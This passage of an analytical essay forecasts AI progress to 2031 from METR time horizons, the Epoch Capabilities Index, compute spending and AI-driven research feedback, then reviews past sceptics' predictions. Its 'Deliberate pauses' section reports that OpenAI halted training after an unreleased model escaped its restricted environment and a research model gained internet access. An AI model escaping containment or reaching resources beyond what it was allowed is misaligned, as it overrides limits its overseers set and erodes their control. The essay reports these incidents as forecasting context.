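3. The model attempts every task several times.
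4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people $t$ minutes. A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable model, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes.

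The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two points on the model's curve give $\alpha = 3.31$ and $\beta = 0.405$, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third.

A model may consistently succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first estimated at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

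The human times are less reliable than the curve suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The people METR timed were also new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says that someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

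### From four minutes to sixteen hours

*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
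| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (date added) | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in under three years, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. No plausible measurement error could account for growth that large, but the most recent values are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as stressing that these estimates are extremely noisy.

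The noise comes from a shortage of long tasks, since most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. To find where a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. In January 2026 METR released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to re-estimate 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. In March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, or a third of one doubling, so it hardly affects the trend.

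METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and it added no model to its tracker in the three months after Claude Mythos Preview. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

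The horizon has grown exponentially, and its doubling time has shortened. In March 2025 METR compared several curves and found that an exponential fitted the data since 2019 much better than a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Using the January 2026 data, METR estimated 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

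### Whether every doubling is the same size

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but reject human time as a measure of difficulty. For example, judging whether a stack of boxes will fall takes people seconds but has been hard for AI, while multiplying long numbers takes people a long time and computers almost none.

Nguyen and Fithian tested how serious this is for METR's own tasks by fitting a curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Across the whole set, human time predicted difficulty for AI fairly well, which is a reasonable answer to Marcus and Davis for software. But difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to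 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 took place in that flat region, so it probably exaggerates how much the models improved. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours is more impressive for the same reason. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result is a reason for caution about extending the line past 16 hours, because nobody knows how quickly difficulty increases with task length there. A month-long task might be far harder for a model than a week-long one, or only slightly harder once the model can plan and keep notes.

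### Five more years

Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is the highest figure in the table above that lies below METR's limit, so it makes a convenient starting point. If the horizon doubles every $d$ days, then five years (1,826 days) later it will be

$$H = 12 \times 2^{1826/d} \text{ hours}$$

A working year is about 2,000 hours. The table uses three doubling times: 207 days, which is close to METR's original seven months; four months, which fits much of the recent data; and 89 days, which is also a METR estimate.

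| Doubling time | Growth in five years | Horizon in February 2031 | Horizon reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 450 times | Under 3 working years | Spring 2030 |
| 4 months | 33,000 times | About 200 working years | Mid-2028 |
| 89 days | 1.5 million times | About 9,000 working years | Late 2027 |

The five-year extrapolations differ by a factor of more than 3,000 because their doubling times are fitted to different periods of the same history. METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 gives 94 working years. Starting the fit one year later gives about 9,000.

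No rule determines the right starting date. An earlier start averages over more models, but many of them worked quite differently from today's. A later start describes current methods better, but includes so few models that one lucky measurement can change the slope. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If the horizon doubled every four months for one year and every 207 days for the next four, it would reach about six working years.

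The starting value matters less. If the 12 hours is replaced with each end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the higher result is 13 times the lower one, a difference of fewer than four doublings. Those doublings take about eleven months at 89 days each, or about two years at 207 days each.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes this kind of projection more carefully. It fits one line to the leading models since 2019 and another to those since 2023, leaves out any model with a horizon above 16 hours, and extends both lines to horizons of a working day, week, month and year. To get a range of dates, it repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a random selection of the models. It notes that the range reflects only the choice of models, not the uncertainty in METR's tasks, so the true range must be wider.

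A horizon of 200 working years is difficult to interpret. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them at the same time. A 200-year task would have to be one connected piece of work longer than four careers, and nobody could time a person doing it. Even timing a month-long task would cost about $100,000, assuming four testers each work 167 hours at $150 an hour.

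The slowest row of the table is therefore the most informative. If the 2019 trend merely continued, by 2031 models would complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly three years, provided a program can grade the result. In its 2025 paper, METR concluded more modestly that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month, if its results carry over to real software work. For tasks like METR's, then, how far models would get in five years is not the weak part of the argument.

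### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar because the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. An accountant, for example, has to get far more than half of tax returns right.

The length of the delay depends on how much reliability a job requires. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about one-eleventh of the 50% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. METR finds that the two horizons grow at very similar rates, so the 80% horizon should reach any given length later than the 50% horizon does, by about 14 months if the doubling time is four months and about two years if it is 207 days. Neither delay would invalidate a five-year forecast on its own.

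The gap is much larger at 99% success. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 reaches that level at tasks of about seven seconds, more than eleven doublings below its 50% horizon. Closing that gap would take nearly four years at the faster pace and more than six at the slower one. The seven-second figure is rough because it comes from extending the curve far beyond the two points used here. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

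Toby Ord proposed a simpler relationship in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. The 80% horizon is then always about a third of the 50% horizon. That would give Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate. One explanation is that the model always fails some short tasks but easily completes some long ones, as METR saw with GPT-5. If so, an employer could get more reliable work by learning which tasks to give the model, without waiting for a better one.

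### How wide the forecast should be

Forecasters have extrapolated technological trends for decades, so it is possible to check how well the method works. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), using historical data on the costs of 53 technologies. They took the data up to some past date, extrapolated from them, and compared the forecast with what happened next. They describe each technology by the equation

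$$y_s = y_{s-1} + \mu + n_s$$

Here $y_s$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $s$, $\mu$ is the average change per year, called the drift, and $n_s$ is a random shock with a standard deviation of $K$. A forecaster who estimates the drift from $m$ past yearly changes and looks $t$ years ahead should expect an error whose variance is roughly

$$K^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

The $t$ term comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The $t^2/m$ term comes from uncertainty about the drift. If the estimated drift is slightly wrong, the forecast is off by that amount every year, so the total error grows in proportion to $t$ and its square in proportion to $t^2$. A longer history reduces this part of the error but not the part from future shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that the errors in their historical tests grew much as their theory predicted, once they allowed for correlation between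 shocks in neighbouring years.

The formula applies equally to time horizons if $y$ counts doublings. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled 7.5 times in 2.9 years, or about 2.6 times a year. Growth at that average pace would have brought 4.5 doublings by the time of o1, and the actual number was 3.3. The next step, to GPT-5, was half a doubling larger than the average pace implied, and the step from there to Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.7 larger. After adjusting for the different gaps between releases, $K$ comes to about 1 doubling. With $m = 3$ and $t = 5$, the variance is

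$$1^2 \times \left(5 + \frac{25}{3}\right) \approx 13.3$$

and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 3.7 doublings. The central forecast is $5 \times 2.6 = 13$ doublings, which turns 12 hours into about 50 working years. Two standard deviations either way give a range from 5.7 to 20.3 doublings. At the low end the horizon in 2031 is under four working months, and at the high end it is more than 7,000 working years.

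Three steps are too few to estimate $K$ well, and they include METR's measurement errors. Still, the calculation explains why the doubling times in the table lead to such different results. With about three years of history, almost two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the drift. Using the whole series since 2019 increases $m$ and narrows the range, but this assumes that the drift stayed constant throughout, and the evidence suggests that it rose in 2024. The formula also assumes that the drift will not change in the next five years.

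Farmer and Lafond found that many technologies have followed exponential trends for decades, which gives defenders some support. But those trends were mostly in costs. The cost per watt of a solar panel can be measured directly, whereas METR has to infer how difficult a task is for AI from how long it takes people.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of tests into one score, without using human task times. Most models have been run on only some of the tests, but there is enough overlap to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

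The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since. Epoch AI more recently put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without that training gained 6 points a year. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier pace is less well established than the later one.

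Epoch AI also cautions that the acceleration may not be general. It appeared in measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one other test, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress there has sped up further. METR had access to unpublished data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent speedup. Anthropic removed most of the evidence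 that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it.

At 15 points a year, the best model's score would rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 225 in August 2030. That 75-point gain is nearly four times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nobody knows whether a score of 225 would mean AGI, because the index ranks models against each other and has no mark for human level. Epoch AI cannot say what score a competent lawyer or engineer would get across all the tests.

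One way to supply the missing mark is to convert the index into time horizons. The technology writer Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a gain of fifteen points a year means the horizon doubles every four months, in line with the recent METR data. This agreement should reassure anyone who doubts METR's statistics, but it adds less to the case for AGI because both measures rely on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

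### From checkable tasks to whole jobs

METR itself says that an 8-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Its tasks come almost entirely from computing and can be done by someone without background context, whereas most jobs involve other people and work that can't be scored automatically. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes other differences between the tasks and real work that METR has acknowledged. None of the tasks requires a model to cooperate or compete with anyone, few require it to use a scarce resource sparingly, and very few carry a severe penalty for a mistake.

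These differences affect the results. Models did worse on METR's messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when a program marked it. A software change can pass every automatic test and still be too badly organised for the next programmer to use. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

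METR had found a similar weakness with a task that has an easily measured result but no fixed end. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours, worth about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models then worked on an already highly optimised version with up to $10,000 each. For each model, METR estimated the budget at which it and a person would achieve equal gains, with the model being better value only below that budget. The estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the models were good at finding cheap improvements and fell behind people when progress required more spending.

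Data from real work allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed its researchers' tasks unaided.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October these agents still failed on more than half of the tasks that take people two to four hours, although METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for a model released in February. Part of the difference probably comes from who estimates the task times, since a researcher who knows the project needs less time than the newcomers METR hired. Naam says estimates of this effect go as high as tenfold. He calculates that at 80% success, agents could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons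 estimated from the Epoch index were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

That gap is only about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months at the faster pace or three years at the slower one. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. OpenAI's other figures suggest faster progress. In October its agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they completed a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which at least matches METR's original trend. Both observations could be correct if agents are improving faster at completing long tasks some of the time than at completing short tasks reliably.

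Witkin concludes that METR's measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because success on real research tasks rose so much in the same year. But an average can hide very uneven progress. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

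The unevenness is probably greater between professions than within OpenAI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software with other areas, including driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends from very different starting points, though much of the data was less reliable. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten. AGI has to cover the full range of intellectual work, so it would arrive only when the slowest essential skills reached human level. If a skill's horizon were one minute today and doubled every year, it would reach 32 minutes in 2031, even if the software horizon were many working years long by then.

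## What has to continue for the pace to hold

AI has improved quickly while companies have rapidly increased the computing power, money and staff they devote to it. A five-year extrapolation assumes that these inputs will keep growing about as fast, or that something else will make up for a slowdown.

### Shulman's argument from inputs

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train an AGI. Carl Shulman treats this uncertainty as a reason to expect one soon. In an interview that Benson-Tilsen quotes in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he said that the computation used for machine learning had been growing four times as fast as it did for most of the history of AI. Researchers are therefore working through the possible amounts unusually quickly, which gives each year an unusually high chance of reaching enough.

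Suppose AGI requires a training run somewhere between the size of today's largest and ten billion times that size, and each factor of ten in that range is equally likely to contain the required size. If the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.5 each year, they will cover 3.3 of the ten factors in five years, which gives a 33% chance of AGI. If they grow by 40% a year, they will cover 0.7 of a factor in that time, which gives a 7% chance. I chose the range for illustration, but with any wide range, the chance per year falls when growth slows.

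Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic but points out that it works only if every necessary input is growing. New ideas are an input too, and he says their supply is growing much more slowly, because many new researchers think alike and concentrate on enlarging, applying or varying existing methods. Adding people also does little to speed up a chain of discoveries in which each depends on the one before. If there is only a one-in-five chance that existing ideas are enough, the 33% in the example drops to about 7%.

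Benson-Tilsen's objection is hard to test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that staff numbers at the leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, but nobody has a way to count how many of those people are looking for deep new ideas. He does not strongly believe that such ideas are missing.

### Whether laboratories can keep changing methods

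In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski answered that AI companies have changed their methods when the old ones approached a limit. A model that only learns to predict human text can at best match what people write. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was also trained on people's judgements of its answers. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so this raised the limit. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was also trained on tasks with checkable answers, so it could improve even where no person had supplied an example or a judgement.

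Models without o1's kind of training have improved less than half as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best models, which supports Demski's view of how much changes of method matter. More than half of the recent pace therefore seems to depend on one such change. That is good evidence that companies can find these changes, but it also means progress could slow if they don't find another.

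Benson-Tilsen does not have to count either change as a new idea, because both relied on reinforcement learning, which is decades old. He also warns that having some version of a missing ingredient does not mean having its full power. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned by playing against itself. Creatures also competed with one another as they evolved, but in far richer conditions than a board game, and he doubts that AlphaZero's success brings us most of the way to what evolution produced.

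Mateusz, who attended a live session of the debate, objected that each repair may expose another weakness that nobody had anticipated, as in a game of whack-a-mole. Demski's point that failed experiments use few resources suggests that researchers will succeed eventually, but not necessarily within five years. ChatGPT and o1 came 22 months apart, and at that rate there is time for two or three more changes by the end of 2031. Whether that is enough depends on how many ideas current models lack.

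Demski also argued that companies do not have to fix every weakness themselves, because if models become good enough at AI research, they can take over the search for fixes. His forecast of about even odds of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 therefore depends heavily on automating that research.

### Money, chips and electricity

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used to train notable models has grown fourfold to fivefold a year since 2010, although good data since 2024 are scarce. The total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown more slowly, about 3.3-fold a year. Training computation can't grow faster than chip capacity forever, but it could for several more years. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments, so it could move some computing from experiments to final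 training runs, though it would then do fewer experiments.

The money comes mainly from a few companies. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in the full year. Some of that total is unrelated to AI, but most of it is for chips and data centres.

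To see how long this could last, take $725 billion, the total for 2026 that Tom's Hardware reported earlier in the year, and the 77% increase on 2025 that it represented. Five more years at that rate would give, in billions of dollars,

$$725 \times 1.77^5 \approx 12{,}600$$

or $12.6 trillion in 2031. The world's economy now produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so spending by these four companies would rise from 0.6% of that amount to more than 10%. If the world economy grows by 5% a year in money terms, the share in 2031 would be about 8%. People, firms and governments invest around a quarter of world output in everything from houses to railways, so four companies would account for about a third of all investment. It is hard to see who would pay for that unless AI had already made the economy much larger.

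Spending growth will therefore almost certainly slow before 2031, and may start to slow next year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for 2027. That would be about 60% above this year's planned spending, or less if the estimate covers more than four companies.

The companies are also running short of their own cash. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta had a combined cash shortfall of $45 billion in the third quarter after paying for their investments, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier. Sales at Amazon's cloud business grew by 39%, less than half as fast as the four companies' capital spending. The companies can borrow to cover the shortfall for as long as lenders expect AI to pay off.

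Cloud companies' spending plans for the next few years vary. *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Google's parent company expects to spend noticeably more in 2027 and has committed over $1 trillion to purchases, leases and other obligations. Oracle, a smaller cloud company, expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall.

Data centres also need electricity. Oracle plans to add 7 gigawatts of capacity over the next few years, enough for more than five million American homes. If a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to build and fill with chips, $12.6 trillion would buy about 250 gigawatts in a single year, roughly half of what the United States uses on average. Delays already affect much smaller plans. Microsoft cut its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late.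 Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of the year, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Computing power would keep growing even if companies spent the same amount every year, because they would keep adding chips, and newer chips do more work for the same money. But growth would be slower than the recent 3.3 times a year.

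### Better algorithms and data

Companies also get more out of each chip by improving algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching a given level of performance with less computation. Cunningham and colleagues say the time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain that include later stages of training range from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 10.

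These figures allow a rough calculation of what a slowdown in computing would do. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a threefold gain in efficiency helps as much as three times the computation. They estimate that the Epoch index rises by about 6.5 points each time the product of the two grows 2.7-fold. If training compute grows by a factor $g_T$ each year and efficiency by a factor $g_A$, then

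$$\text{points a year} = 6.5 \times \ln(g_T \times g_A)$$

The table uses their figure of 3 for $g_A$.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Points a year on the index |
|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 17 |
| 2 times | 12 |
| None | 7 |

The first row is close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch AI has measured recently. But the match is partly luck, because training compute also grew quickly before 2024, when the index rose by only 8 points a year. If the formula is roughly right, progress would continue even if training runs stopped growing, but at 7 points a year, less than half its recent pace. Naam's rule equates five points with one doubling of the time horizon, so the horizon would still double every eight or nine months.

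However, better algorithms may depend on bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency improved more at large scale than at small scale, about 2.5 times a year against 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the training compute. If $A = 100$ and $T = 10$, then $C = 100$. Making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing, because there is too little computation to use them. Making the computer ten times bigger raises $C$ to 10,000. If reality is anything like this, a shortage of chips would slow both inputs at once, and the last row of the table is too optimistic. But perhaps researchers found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept growing. If they ran short, they might look for other kinds.

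Scott Alexander considers this a good reason to expect later dates. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he expects the world to run short of computing power around 2028 and thinks this could slow progress more than he had assumed. A shortage in 2028 would fall in the middle of the five years in question. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034.

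Data could also become scarce. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. Removing bad text is a one-time gain, but companies can keep writing new tasks with checkable answers, and AI might be able to help with that. Companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to running short.

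### How much of the research AI already does

The most important reason to think progress could continue despite these limits is that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. These two levels cover more than 90% of the work, and Claude is not fully autonomous in any of it. Anthropic based the figures on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work.

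The 26% is a share of the work, not an increase in speed. If Claude finished that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only $1/(1 - 0.26) \approx 1.35$ times as fast. Claude also speeds up much of the other work, but the work people still have to do themselves limits the overall speedup. If that is a tenth of the work and they do it at their old pace, research can never go more than ten times as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

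Direct estimates of the speedup are unreliable. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The recent acceleration in Anthropic's capability index is also too uncertain to show that the pace has doubled.

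Toby Ord told Wiblin that a researcher who hands over a four-hour task misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it. The time saved may therefore overstate how much research speeds up, particularly if later ideas depend on that understanding.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Better models speed up research, which produces still better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

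1. How much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
2. How much research effort grows when the best model gains one point on the Epoch index. They call this $\varepsilon$, and it is the least certain of the three.
3. How much the index rises when efficiency improves, which is the 6.5 used above.

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

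$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad \text{so } \varepsilon > 0.15$$

For the pace to hold, each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity had quadrupled over those 16 points, as the staff survey implies, the gain would be about 9% a point, less than the 15% needed.

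At 9%, one extra point eventually leads to another 0.6 of a point, since $6.5 \times 0.09 \approx 0.6$. That 0.6 leads to a further 0.36, and the total levels off near 2.5 points. At 15%, each point leads to one more full point, so the total keeps growing. Under the estimate, feedback could therefore speed up progress considerably, but it could not replace the growth in chips and staff.

The conclusion depends on which estimates are used. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate the paper cites, and research effort still only triples, the first quantity rises from 1 to about 2.1. The threshold then drops to about 7%, and a gain of 9% a point would already exceed it. But if productivity has only doubled since early 2025, the gain is about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds. Two of the researchers who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" in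 a piece for METR and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

The average may also hide a recent increase in the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising, and cite OpenAI's report in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from roughly $150 a day in early July to $600 by late August. Those figures measure AI use, which suggests that researchers find it valuable but does not show how much faster they make discoveries.

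As AI speeds up AI research, shortages could weaken the feedback loop. AI can propose more experiments than a company has chips to run, and it may use up the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that many researchers think today's agents reach only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy improvements.

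Ord thinks the outcome depends on what kind of work AI progress requires. It may mostly take hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that help. Current models may be able to do this, and growth could then be explosive. But progress may instead require rare creative ideas, such as the original idea of building intelligence from networks of simple units, which models have not shown they can produce. He considers explosive growth credible but thinks it probably won't happen.

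The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model to a fixed goal as fast as possible, shows how much small improvements can add up. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. AI agents have added little so far, but they might find many more improvements if they could test such ideas using few resources. The contest only measures how fast training reaches a fixed goal, so it cannot show whether small improvements would also produce a model that learns from as little experience as a person does.

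Demski's hope that AI research can take off before models overcome their other weaknesses is consistent with this analysis, because the loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. Progress would speed up most where computers can check the results, as in programming and mathematics, and might speed up little elsewhere. They add that the acceleration could spread if a system working on a narrow benchmark discovered a much more data-efficient way to learn, which would then help with everything. That would be the kind of idea Benson-Tilsen says is missing, and no AI is known to have produced one.

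### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, as models became better at breaking out of the restricted environments in which it trains and tests them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped. It paused again in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (The Tribune). *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access.

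These pauses barely affect a five-year forecast, since 11 days is less than a tenth of a doubling if capabilities double every four months. A year-long pause across the whole industry would matter far more, because at that rate it would mean three fewer doublings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace in September, but that President Trump rejected new rules. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society decided to lift it. He admits that companies might keep accumulating chips during the moratorium and race ahead once it ended.

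## How earlier predictions by sceptics and optimists turned out

Many older forecasts about AI can now be checked. Defenders of machine learning often argue that people who doubt AGI will be wrong because sceptics have been wrong every time. For example, people said that computers would never play good chess or translate well, and computers now do both. A fair test of this argument has to use predictions with a known wording, date and outcome, and it has to count the optimists' mistakes as well.

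### Dreyfus and Simon

The best-known failed sceptic is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired in the 1960s to assess work on AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reported that a program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960 and that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Both statements were about programs that already existed, but a popular story, repeated in the chess.com article *MacHack Attack*, has him saying that no program could beat even a ten-year-old at chess. A program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), but this did not contradict either statement in his report.

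The popular story misquotes Dreyfus, but his theory did imply a prediction about chess programs. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including which other pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that a program that ignored this would play crudely, and one that tried to consider everything would get stuck in a loop. IBM's Deep Blue did neither when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so Dreyfus was wrong about chess.

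Dreyfus called everyday activities such as using language "totally intractable" for digital computers. A letter in The New York Review of Books defended the same view with the sentence "The book is in the pen", which a translator can get right only by knowing how big books and pens are. Dreyfus thought that progress would need another sort of computer, and quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion of a machine that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities, and in which no single component would have a simple, easily described function. That is a fair description of a neural network. Dreyfus was right that the hand-written rules of his day would not master language, but wrong that progress would need another sort of computer, because neural networks run on digital computers.

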